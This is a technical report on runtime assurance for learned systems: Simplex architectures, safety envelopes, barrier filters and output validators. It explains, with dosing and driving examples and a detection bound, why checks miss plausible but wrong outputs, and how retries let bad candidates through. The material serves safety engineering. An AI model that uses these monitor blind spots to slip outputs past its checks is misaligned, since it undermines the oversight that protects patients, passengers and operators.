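# Why range and envelope checks miss plausible but wrong outputs from capable models

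## What runtime checks are for and which errors concern us

A runtime check is a test that software applies to a system's output or state during operation, before the output takes effect or just as it does. Such checks have long been common in everything from booking forms, which reject a thirteenth month, to infusion pumps, which have a maximum rate. Many airliners with electronic flight controls prevent the pilot from raising the nose past the angle at which the wings stall. Engineers put checks behind components they cannot fully trust. Increasingly, those components are machine learning models whose answers go straight to a vehicle, a patient's chart or a company database.

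Range and envelope checks stop outputs that break a stated limit. They miss the *plausible but wrong output*, which satisfies every stated limit and format rule but is incorrect for the case at hand. This report covers only unintentional errors, not models that try to deceive a monitor.

### Why a simple part guards a complex one

Verifying a component means showing that it meets its requirements, and the standard can be strict. Commercial aviation requires safety evidence for any failure likelier than about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on guarding complex controllers. Many useful components will never come close to that standard. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives two examples. In the first, a patient recovering from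 surgery presses a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump as a whole has to be safe. In the second, an aircraft's autopilot meets Level A, the highest software safety level, but the flight guidance program that steers it is too complex to meet any level above C.

Large AI models belong on the same list. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) find that applying formal verification directly to such models runs into severe problems because the models are too big and it is hard to specify what they should do. They propose keeping the learned controller and adding a monitor that watches it and a verified controller alongside it.

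That arrangement goes back to Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted decision module switches from an unverified controller to a simple verified one before the system leaves the states declared safe.

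A guard is attractive partly because it reduces verification work. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, whoever verifies the guard can ignore everything the main controller does for the sake of performance. The guard gets no harder to verify when the main controller grows more complex, and nobody has to verify it again when a new version of the controller replaces the old one. This is very convenient for a team that swaps in a new model every few months. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a guard adds to confidence in the main controller but cannot substitute for that confidence.

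An F-16 incident shows what a runtime guard is good at. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to detect an imminent collision, but it did not have to judge whether the turn had been a good idea.

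### The common checks

The simplest runtime check is the *range check*, which tests whether a value lies between fixed lower and upper limits. Some systems reject a value outside the limits, and others clamp it, which means they replace it with the nearest limit. If the limits are −1 and 1, a command of 3.7 becomes 1. A *rate-of-change check* compares a value with the previous one and limits the difference. If a room thermometer reads 21 degrees and then 48 a minute later, both readings may be within range, but the jump suggests a fault.

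A *safety envelope* is the set of physical states or actions declared safe, which a controller is not allowed to leave. It usually involves several quantities at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it would pass a check on position alone, but it can no longer stop in time. The envelope must therefore include speed as well as distance.

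For text and data, the usual check is an *output validator*, software that accepts or rejects a model's answer or tool call based on its format, types, allowed values and written rules. A tool call is a model's request to run a function, such as a database search, with particular arguments. Some validators work while the model is still writing. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, an API feature, makes a model's responses follow a schema supplied by the developer, so every required field is present and every field with a fixed list of options contains one of those options. Other validators inspect the finished call. The validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks that the function exists, the argument names match, the required arguments are present and each value has the right data type. *Gecko* (2026) goes a little further by using a language model as the validator. The model's instructions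 include common-sense ranges, such as 0 to 1 for an interest rate or 0 to 12 for a clock hour, and tell it to treat an argument as valid when in doubt.

A system needs something to do when a check fails, which engineers call the *fallback*. A car can brake to a halt, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it may circle in a safe place. The Boeing 777 has a second controller based on the 747's control laws, which Sha describes as mature, simple and well understood after more than 25 years of use. Software that answers questions can withhold the answer or pass the case to a person.

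### The accepted set and the correct set

Suppose a model orders doses of a drug in a hospital, and a range check accepts any dose from 1 to 10 mg. The right dose is 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a 20 kg child needs 2 mg. The model orders 7 mg because it used the weight of another patient, who weighs 70 kg. The check accepts the order because 7 mg is within the range, and the child is due to receive three and a half times the right dose.

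Two sets describe what happened. The *accepted set* contains everything the check lets through. The *correct set* contains what is right for this case, and it changes with the context. Write A for the accepted set and C(x) for the correct set, where x stands for all the facts that bear on the case:

- A = every dose from 1 mg to 10 mg, whoever the patient is
- C(x) = 0.1 mg × the patient's weight in kilograms, give or take rounding

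An output y is plausible but wrong when it is in A and not in C(x). A dose of 7 mg is plausible but wrong for the child, though it is correct for the 70 kg patient.

The limits are reasonable. At 0.1 mg per kilogram, a range of 1 to 10 mg covers the right dose for every patient between 10 and 100 kg, which includes most hospital patients. But a range wide enough for all of them contains many doses that are wrong for any one of them. Because the check uses only the dose, no choice of limits would let it accept 7 mg for an adult and reject 7 mg for a child. The check can also reject correct doses, such as 0.6 mg for a 6 kg infant or 12 mg for a 120 kg adult.

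*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which sets out a standard vocabulary for dependability engineering, gives two reasons why a service can fail. Either the service departs from its specification, or the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. For a runtime check, the *specification* is the written statement of what the check must enforce. The child's order complies with the check's specification, "between 1 and 10 mg", but that range was never a full description of a correct dose.

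When a full description is available, the two sets coincide. Sha gives the example of a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. A small verified component lets the program rearrange the items in a list but never add, delete or alter one, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. A timer detects when the program takes too long. If anything fails, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. A list that passes is correctly sorted, whatever produced it (Sha allows for a human doing the sorting), because correct sorting means only that the list contains the same items, in order.

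Control commands are different because often nobody can determine in the moment whether a steering command is correct. Sha's rule is therefore to reject a command that might lead to instability and otherwise to give it "the benefit of doubt". This is reasonable when the aim is to keep an aircraft flying, but it deliberately allows some incorrect commands through, including every plausible but wrong output.

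The size of the difference depends on the task and the model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured it for tool calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares a model's call with the expected function and arguments. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, already produced calls in valid format every time. Forcing them to follow the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points, and about 45% of their calls remained wrong. With a third model, Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%, probably because it fixed the format of calls that were otherwise correct. These error rates come from small models, so they are weak evidence about the best current ones. The unchanged accuracy of the first two models is more informative, because enforcing a format cannot correct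 calls that are already in that format.

### Four ways to pass and be wrong

An output that passes a runtime check can still have the wrong value, apply to the wrong object, rest on a misreading of the situation, or omit something it should include.

The 7 mg order names the right child and the right drug but has a wrong value. Such errors can do a lot of damage downstream. In an experiment in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), putting a single wrong argument that satisfied the schema in an agent's first tool call raised the share of runs that ended in error from 52.4% to 74.5%.

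A model can also act on the wrong object. For example, it can correctly calculate a dose of 2 mg for the child, then file the order under the 70 kg patient. The dose is within limits and the patient exists, so the order passes the check. An agent can make the same mistake by deleting the wrong file, when the file name is valid and the agent has permission to change the folder. The child's 7 mg dose began as a similar mix-up inside the model's calculation, but reached the check as a wrong value. Zheng and colleagues argue that an interface between a learned component and the rest of a system should carry much more than a format, including units, the period for which a statement holds, and where it came from. If the order recorded whose weight was used in the calculation, someone would at least have a chance to notice the mismatch.

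A misread situation is harder to see in the output, because every field may be correct individually. For example, an order for 2 mg may be the right dose for a 20 kg child, but the child should get nothing because they are still drowsy from a dose given an hour ago. Verma tested a simple version of this error with requests that none of the available functions could handle, so the model should have made no call. Qwen3-8B made a call anyway in 8.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 21% and Mistral-7B in 54%. Llama and Mistral had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary calls, so how well a model fills in a call is a poor guide to whether it will recognize that no call is needed.

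An output can also be wrong because it omits something. The order for 2 mg may give the right dose but leave out how many hours must pass before the next one, or a summary of the child's history may be accurate in every sentence but not mention an allergy. A validator can require a field to be present, which catches the omissions that someone foresaw when writing the schema, but there is probably no field for a fact that matters only to this child.

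The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Recalculating the dose from the child's weight would expose the 7 mg dose as wrong, but it wouldn't catch the problem with the drowsy child's 2 mg dose, because the formula also gives 2 mg.

### Counting what a check catches

Three terms describe how well a check performs. *Coverage* is the share of the model's failures that the check catches in time; a warning that arrives after the nurse has given the drug does not count. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the check rejects or flags. A *missed error* is a wrong output that the check accepts. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinctions in slightly different words. They define coverage as the probability that a protective technique works given that an error has occurred, and they name two ways a detector can fail, the false alarm and the "unsignaled failure".

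With invented numbers, suppose the model writes 1,000 dose orders, of which 40 are wrong.

| | Check rejects | Check accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order is wrong | 10 caught | 30 missed | 40 |
| Order is correct | 12 false alarms | 948 passed | 960 |
| Total | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

The check catches 10 of the 40 wrong orders, so its coverage is 25%. It also flags 12 of the 960 correct orders, all for infants or heavy adults, so its false alarm rate is 1.25%. The share of wrong orders falls from 4.0% before the check to 3.1% (30 of 978) among the orders that pass. The check removes doses outside its range, possibly the most dangerous ones, but it misses most of the errors.

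Overall agreement is a misleading way to score such a check. Its verdict is right for 958 of the 1,000 orders, but a check that accepted everything would be right for 960.

The hospital would not have the table's count of 30 missed errors. Its log would show 22 rejections and 978 orders that went through normally. The missed errors are *silent failures*, meaning that they raise no error and every component reports success. (Avižienis and colleagues use that phrase for a system that stops producing any output.) To count the missed errors, somebody would have to go back and compare the accepted orders with the patients.

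## How Simplex controllers, safety envelopes and output validators decide

Suppose a learned model drives a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) toward a stalled truck. The brakes can slow the car by 6 m/s every second. Ten times a second, a runtime check decides whether the model keeps control by testing whether the car could still stop before the truck if it first carried out the model's latest command. The check cannot determine whether the model is driving well.

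### One decision cycle

In the Simplex architecture, each cycle has four steps:

1. The main controller, here the model, proposes a command, such as holding the current speed.
2. The decision module predicts the state the car would be in at the next check if it carried out that command.
3. The module tests whether the fallback, here full braking, could keep the car safe from the predicted state onward.
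4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the fallback takes control.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to do the third step. Engineers can calculate in advance all the states from which the fallback works, so the module only has to test whether the predicted state is one of them. That calculation may be intractable for a complicated system, so the module can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state. It accepts the command if the simulated car breaks no limit on the way and reaches a state in which it can safely remain, such as a standstill. However, the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

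For the car, it is enough to use the formula v²/(2a), which gives the distance a vehicle moving at speed v with braking deceleration a needs to stop. Phan, Grosu and colleagues use the same formula for a small ground rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. At 15 m/s and 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 225/12, or 18.75 m. The car also covers 1.5 m in the 0.1 s between checks, so the module has to switch to the brakes while the truck is still 20.25 m away. The model can hold the car's speed until the truck is about 20 m ahead without the check interfering.

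That figure assumes the car doesn't speed up between checks. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of distance rules for self-driving cars, the safe distance leaves room to stop even if the car behind accelerates as hard as it can for the whole reaction time (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023, *Slow Down, Move Over*). If our car can accelerate at 3 m/s², the switching distance grows to about 21 m.

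The time between checks matters more when both vehicles are moving. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, gives machine-checked proofs for Simplex controllers on drones. In one case, a drone has to move sideways before an oncoming drone reaches it. To calculate the switching distance, the formula adds the time needed to move aside to the longest time between checks, then multiplies the sum by the highest speed at which the drones could approach each other.

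The switching point depends on the fallback. If the car's emergency braking were only 3 m/s², it would need 37.5 m to stop and the switch would have to come at 39 m, however good the model was. Sha makes the same point about the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of the simpler backup.

Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. The F-16 system that rescued the unconscious pilot holds its recovery maneuver until the jet is clear of the ground. According to Phan and colleagues, the traditional Simplex design never hands control back. They retrain a neural controller while the fallback is in control, penalizing each proposed command from which the fallback could not have recovered, and then return control to the neural controller. They tested this penalty during training on an inverted pendulum,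 a standard balancing task. Controllers trained with it proposed no unrecoverable commands in 1,000 test runs. When a safe controller instead replaced the unrecoverable commands during training, and the learner trained on the replacements, the resulting controllers proposed an unrecoverable command in every run.

### Black-box Simplex

The original design requires a verified fallback, which is hard to provide if the fallback is a neural network or solves a difficult optimization problem at every step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement by having the decision module do more, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

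In this design, the fallback proposes a plan that begins with the main controller's command and continues with commands meant to bring the system to safety. The module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system would stay within its limits throughout, and would still do so if the last command were repeated forever. If the module accepts the plan, it stores it and carries out the first command. If it rejects the plan, or cannot finish checking it in time, it carries out the next command from the last plan it accepted.

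For the car, an accepted plan might be to hold speed for a tenth of a second, then brake to a halt and stay there. If the next plan fails the test, the car keeps following the old one and brakes.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays within its limits whatever the two controllers output, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe plans. The stored plan then stays safe because the module only ever replaces it with another safe plan. A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so they also prove that the main controller keeps full control if the system could recover from each of its commands, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

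They tested the design in two sets of simulations. In the first, robots spaced around a circle had to swap sides without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With seven robots, the fallback at one point produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it and followed the stored plan, and no robots collided. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans, but every robot still reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

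The second set used F-16s flying toward the center of a circle. The fallback was a group of neural networks adapted from a collision avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, and anything within 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-box Simplex, with a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much larger detours. With fifteen, the networks alone allowed a collision. Under black-box Simplex, the aircraft formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed, and the closest pair passed 1,500.5 feet apart.

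Those results are impressive for a system built from two unreliable controllers. The module enforced a minimum distance of 1,500 feet, and the aircraft came within six inches of that limit because nothing in the design rewards keeping a larger distance. A check of this kind enforces the limit its designers set, so its value depends heavily on whether they set the right one.

### Envelopes that limit how fast safety runs out

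A Simplex switch is abrupt. Our car drives normally until the truck is 20 m away and then brakes as hard as it can. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear out machinery and make passengers uncomfortable, and they describe a smoother method that uses a *barrier function*.

A barrier function, h(x), assigns a number to each state x. The number is at least 0 in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the car, let d be the distance to the truck:

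h = d − v²/(2 × 6)

This is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. The envelope is the set of states where h ≥ 0. To keep the car inside it, the check allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant chosen by the designer. (Hobbs and colleagues allow more general functions of h on the right-hand side.) When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches 0 it must fall more and more slowly, and at 0 it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

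For the car, the condition limits acceleration to at most 6 × (h/v − 1) when γ is 1 per second. The table shows this limit at a speed of 15 m/s.

| Distance to the truck | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21.25 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 30 m | 11.25 m | −1.5 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 22.5 m | 3.75 m | −4.5 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

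A car with this check would rarely reach the last row at 15 m/s, because it would have started slowing much earlier. A larger γ delays the intervention and makes it harsher. With γ at 2 per second, the car could hold its speed until the truck was 26.25 m away.

The software that applies the condition acts as a filter. It selects the command closest to what the model proposed from those that satisfy the condition. At 30 m, if the model proposes braking at 2 m/s², the filter passes the command unchanged. If the model proposes holding its speed, the filter changes the command to braking at 1.5 m/s². For a single quantity like acceleration, this is clamping with a limit that depends on the state of the car. When a command has several parts, such as steering and braking, the filter minimizes the squared difference between the proposed command and the one it sends, which a computer can do quickly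 enough to control a vehicle.

The filter measures how close a command is to the model's command, which may be wrong. If the car should have taken the previous exit, the filter makes the smallest change that avoids the truck and leaves the car on the wrong road.

### A closed road with nothing on it

Without the truck, the lane is empty and the model drives straight on, even though the road ahead is closed for bridge repairs.

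If the sensors can detect an obstacle up to 150 m away and find none, the check can treat d as at least 150 m. Then h is at least 131.25 m, and the barrier condition allows any acceleration up to 46.5 m/s², far more than a car can produce. The Simplex test also passes, since the car could easily stop within the empty stretch of road. The checks therefore accept anything the model might propose, in this cycle and the ones that follow. Stronger brakes or more frequent checks would make no difference, because none of the quantities in the test depends on the closure.

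The check works as its designers intended. Strauss and Mitsch explain that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines safety as avoiding collisions. They used a theorem prover to show that cars following the rules do not collide in their model of traffic along a lane. The proof applies equally to a car that mistakenly drives on a closed road, as real driverless cars have done.

A designer could add a rule against entering closed roads and give the check a map of closures. The check would then stop the car, but only if the map included this closure.

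### How output validators decide

Validators for language models similarly test a proposed output and use a fallback if it fails, though most skip the prediction. Suppose the hospital model from the previous section writes each order as a record containing a patient number, a drug and a dose in milligrams.

*Constrained decoding* acts while the model generates text. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The decoding software finds which tokens could still lead to a record in the required format, sets the probability of the others to zero and picks from what remains. In the dose field, for example, only tokens that can form a number are left. Like the barrier filter, this removes only the unacceptable choices.

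The usual tests check the fields, types and allowed values of the finished record. Policy rules can also combine several fields or use information from elsewhere. A hospital might block any order for a discharged patient, and a shop might block refunds above $200 unless a manager has approved them. These rules are the most like a safety envelope, because the result can depend on the state of the system as well as on the output. If an output fails a test, the software can withhold it or have the model generate another.

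A record that passes its schema has every required field, and every value has the declared type and satisfies the schema's lists, ranges and patterns. Whichever model wrote the record, the receiving program can read it and won't crash because the dose is missing. With constrained decoding, this holds only if the model finishes writing, since a record cut off at a length limit may be incomplete. But the schema doesn't check whether the dose suits the patient, so the child's 7 mg order still passes.

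A strict schema can even hide a failure. Suppose the child's chart contains no weight and the model would have written "cannot calculate" if its output were unconstrained. If the dose field accepts only numbers, constrained decoding rules out those words and the model has to write a number. An obvious failure becomes a plausible but wrong output. The designer can avoid this by adding "unknown" to the allowed values. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend that learned components in physical systems report explicitly when an observation is missing or too uncertain.

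### Three conditions

A runtime check prevents a particular harm if the *state estimate* is right, the specification covers the harm and the fallback is safe. The state estimate is the system's computed picture of the world, and the check relies on this picture rather than on the world itself. In the car example, it includes the distance to the truck, and in the hospital example, it includes whatever the patient's record contains.

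Designers can easily overlook a guard's dependence on an accurate state estimate. In the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe that traditional safety monitors are often designed on the assumption that the state estimate is reliable, even though in many modern systems it comes from a neural network. A wrong estimate can make a guard dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an F-16 whose navigation system fails. Unless other software catches the failure, the collision avoidance system could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The guard's prediction also has to be right, and they warn that a safety guarantee no longer holds when the real system departs significantly from its mathematical model.

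A check can allow for small errors of known size. In one test with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues assumed that each position and velocity might be off by up to 0.1 units. The decision module calculated every state the robots might reach, which took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. This method can account for a truck that is half a meter closer than the sensors indicate, but not for a truck the sensors failed to detect.

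The closed road case fails the second condition because the specification covers collisions but not road closures. Writing a specification that fits every situation is hard even for something as simple as not hitting the ground. Under its requirements, the F-16 system must not take over during aerial refueling or during a landing, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground. Its designers could list these exceptions because a fighter jet encounters a limited number of situations, far fewer than a general-purpose language model does.

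Worn brakes would violate the third condition. If they slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 6, it needs about 28 m to stop. The module still switches at 20 m, so the car hits the truck at about 8 m/s. Software that checks painkiller orders can fall back on withholding the order, but that may leave the child in pain. Outside control engineering, there is often no fallback that is safe in every case.

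### The taxiing demonstration

When all three conditions hold, a runtime check can compensate for a very bad model. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the centerline of a runway or taxiway, and this estimate guided the steering. Collins Aerospace and its partners built the safety system around a Boeing research platform. They deliberately used poorly trained networks. One trained only on morning images had to taxi at 4 p.m., and another trained only on afternoon images had to taxi at noon.

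Three conventional monitors also estimated the distance from the centerline, one from GPS, one by detecting the painted line with traditional image processing, and one from measurements of the aircraft's acceleration. The system relied on whichever monitor had the highest confidence. It ordered normal speed, slow speed or a halt based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest if it stopped. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

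In both scenarios the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched in a flight simulator for conditions that would make an unguarded experimental Boeing network fail at the same task. They found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centerline or left the runway. Cofer does not report how many runs the monitors were tested on, so the demonstration is good evidence that the design can work but gives no figure for its coverage.

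A range check on the network's output would probably have done much worse. An estimate of one meter left of the centerline is within any sensible range, even when the aircraft is five meters to the right. The monitors could catch such an error because they measured the same distance in other ways. It also helped that engineers can express "stay on the runway" as a limit on position, and that a taxiing aircraft can stop. If the aircraft had followed the centerline of the wrong taxiway, its distance from that line would have been close to zero, and monitors measuring that distance would not have intervened.

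## What a check can tell from the information it reads

A monitor that reads only an aircraft's distance from a centerline gets the same input on the wrong taxiway as on the right one. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a monitor as observing a run step by step and reaching a verdict from the information available so far. A check can therefore distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones only if they differ in the information it reads.

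### The detection bound

Usually, some readings are a little more common when the output is wrong than when it is correct. The *total variation distance*, written δ, measures how much the readings differ between these two cases. For any set of readings, such as "every dose above 8 mg", we can compare how often a reading falls in that set in each case. δ is the largest difference that any set gives. It is 0 if every reading is equally common in both cases, and 1 if no reading ever occurs in both.

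Write P_wrong(S) for the probability that the reading falls in a set S when the output is wrong, and P_right(S) for the same probability when the output is correct. Any check amounts to a set R of readings that it rejects, so:

- coverage = P_wrong(R)
- false alarm rate = P_right(R)
- coverage − false alarm rate = P_wrong(R) − P_right(R) ≤ δ

The last step holds because δ is the largest difference for any of the sets, and R is one of them. A check that decides partly at random is a mixture of such sets, so the same limit applies.

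This is a standard result in statistics. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) applies it to runtime checks that AI agents write for their own programs. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) states it in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong outputs rejected and the share of correct outputs accepted. Balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½δ, and a check reaches that limit if it rejects exactly the readings that are more common among wrong outputs.

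The range check in our invented hospital caught 25% of the wrong orders and flagged 1.25% of the correct ones, so δ for the dose alone was at least 0.2375. If δ was 0.3, no rule that used only the dose could have caught more than 31.25% of the wrong orders at the same false alarm rate.

### Doses meant for another patient

Suppose a ward has four patients, who weigh 20, 40, 70 and 90 kg. At 0.1 mg per kilogram, they need 2, 4, 7 and 9 mg. The model may mistakenly use the weight of another patient picked at random, order a standard adult dose of 7 mg for everyone, or put the decimal point one place too far to the right. The table shows which doses the model orders when it is right and when it makes each of these mistakes, assuming each patient is equally likely to need an order.

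| Dose ordered | Correct orders | Another patient's weight | Standard adult dose | Decimal slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 mg | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 mg | 25% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 9 mg | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 mg or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| δ | | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

When the model uses another patient's weight, each wrong dose is the correct dose for that other patient. Wrong and correct doses have the same distribution, so δ is 0. An upper limit of 8 mg would catch a quarter of the wrong orders and block a quarter of the correct ones, which is no better than rejecting a quarter of all orders at random. Any other limit on the dose would also do no better than random rejection.

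With the same drug, model and mistakes, the check can do much better if it also reads the patient's weight. The child's 7 mg order, divided by 20 kg, is 0.35 mg per kilogram instead of 0.1. Every correct order has a ratio of 0.1 and no order based on another patient's weight does, so δ rises from 0 to 1.

Checking a dose against the patient's weight does not catch a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the model orders 2 mg for a 20 kg child whose condition the drug does not treat. The dose is 0.1 mg/kg, the same as it would be for a child who needs the drug. The check can catch this error only if it also reads the diagnosis in the child's chart. If the chart is wrong too, the check must read the symptoms or test results behind the diagnosis.

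Xu ran an experiment that closely resembles the swapped weights. An assistant told users a personal detail that was supposed to come from their records, but in half the cases it belonged to someone else. For each of 40 kinds of detail, Xu used four interchangeable values and assigned them at random, which made δ exactly 0. Nine language models judged whether the answer was safe, and all performed at chance. Six of them each scored 100% when given the user's true stored value and a rule to compare it with the answer, but they averaged only 68.2% when given the value without the rule.

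Xu then changed some of the wrong values to a different kind of information from the correct ones, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. When all the wrong values were of this sort, δ was 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%, but the nine models averaged 60.9%. The bound is an upper limit, and a real check may score far below it. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones would probably do better on these mismatches, but no model could beat chance when δ is 0.

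### Omitted properties and shared errors

δ can become small because the specification omits the property that makes the output wrong, so the check never reads it. It can also become small because the check relies on the same wrong state estimate as the model.

The diagnosis and the closed road are examples of omitted properties. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of such omissions in a driving simulator. They planted faults in high-level commands so that the car would skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel budget, often without any risk of collision. In 108 runs, a Simplex check on collision safety detected none of these mission faults, and the car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as with no check. A check that also predicted progress on the mission detected 59%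 of the faults and raised the success rate to 73%. A third check, which read the current state of the mission but did not predict progress, detected 41% of the faults, often too late to act on them, and the success rate stayed at 44%.

Tool calls have the same problem when a rule exists only in the documentation. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested how commercial APIs handle altered parameter values. When the schema stated the constraint in machine-readable form, none of 111 tests failed silently, and the schema validator raised 110 of the errors. When only the written description stated the constraint, 44 of 61 tests failed silently. A validator can enforce only the constraints in its schema. Similarly, a monitor that reads only superficial features of a run may fire no more often on faulty runs than on clean ones, as *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found.

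As an example of a shared error, suppose the hospital's new check divides the dose by the weight written in the order. The model wrote 70 kg, so the check calculates 7/70 = 0.1 and accepts the dose. The specification now contains the right rule, but the check applies it to the wrong weight. More rules would not help if they all used that weight, because nothing calculated from "70 kg" can reveal that the child weighs 20 kg. The check has to get the weight from somewhere else, such as the chart or a scale.

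In self-driving cars, the model and the check are especially prone to sharing errors. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that in a standard Simplex design, the software that interprets the sensor data is outside the safety controller, so the safety argument depends on that software being correct. If it misses a truck, the model and the check both treat the lane as empty.

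Jackson and colleagues doubt that a monitor with its own, simpler perception can be verifiable, intervene only when necessary and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. In their example, a simple monitor brakes when enough laser reflections come from nearby. Depending on the threshold, it may miss a motorcycle that blocks only a few beams, or brake for falling snow. Software that distinguishes snow from obstacles would help, but would probably make the monitor too complex to verify. The researchers propose instead that the main controller select signed sensor readings as evidence that the path is clear, and that a small monitor check this evidence.

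A check can also fail when the error in the estimate it uses is fairly small. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) had a four-legged robot walk past two obstacles using its own estimate of its position. The robot's estimate of the distance it had walked was up to 18% too low, and the experimenters added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in 3 of 10 runs with a standard barrier filter that made no allowance for error in the estimate, and in none of 10 runs with a filter that had a learned margin for error.

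The safer filter needed an upper limit on the error, which the experimenters set high enough to cover both the drift and the error they had added. Designers don't always have such a limit. A filter can also become too cautious if it accepts only commands that are safe for every position the robot might be in. In simulations, such filters sometimes ran out of time because going left was unsafe for some possible positions and going right was unsafe for others.

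### Safety and usefulness when the state is uncertain

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related limit for a gate that accepts or rejects a model's proposed actions. Partial observation means the gate's readings do not fully determine the state of the world.

Imagine our car in fog. There is either a truck ahead or an empty lane, and driving on is safe only if the lane is empty. Three numbers describe the gate's situation:

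- α is the probability that the gate allows the car to drive on when the truck is there.
- β is the probability that it refuses when the lane is empty. This is the loss of usefulness.
- δ is the total variation distance between the sensor readings in the two situations.

Wan and colleagues prove that α + β + δ ≥ 1. When the lane is empty, the gate lets the car drive on with probability 1 − β. When the truck is there, that probability can be lower by at most δ, so it is at least 1 − β − δ. By definition it is also at most α, so 1 − β − δ ≤ α, which rearranges to the theorem.

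With δ = 0.3, keeping α to at most 0.05 means β must be at least 0.65, so the gate would stop the car at least 65% of the time when the lane is empty. The theorem is the detection bound in another form, since the gate's coverage is 1 − α and its false alarm rate is β.

Wan and colleagues also let the gate gather more observations before it decides. Extra measurements or queries can raise δ by creating new information, but repeating the tests does not help if two situations look the same under every available test.

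The car may still be able to drive safely despite the theorem. Engineers may be able to rule out one of the situations in advance, for example by fencing off the road. The gate can also use the fallback or allow only actions that are safe in both situations, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. But it can't reliably allow normal driving on the empty road and prevent it behind the truck when the readings hardly differ.

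### How retries let errors through

When a check rejects an output, many systems ask the model for another. This gives the check another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that every candidate the model proposes is bad, that the check wrongly accepts each one with probability α, and that these mistakes are independent. The check rejects all of k candidates with probability (1 − α)^k, so the probability that a bad one gets through is

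1 − (1 − α)^k

For α = 0.05, this probability is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Wan and colleagues stress that the model need not be trying to fool the check, because varied candidates and repeated tries are enough.

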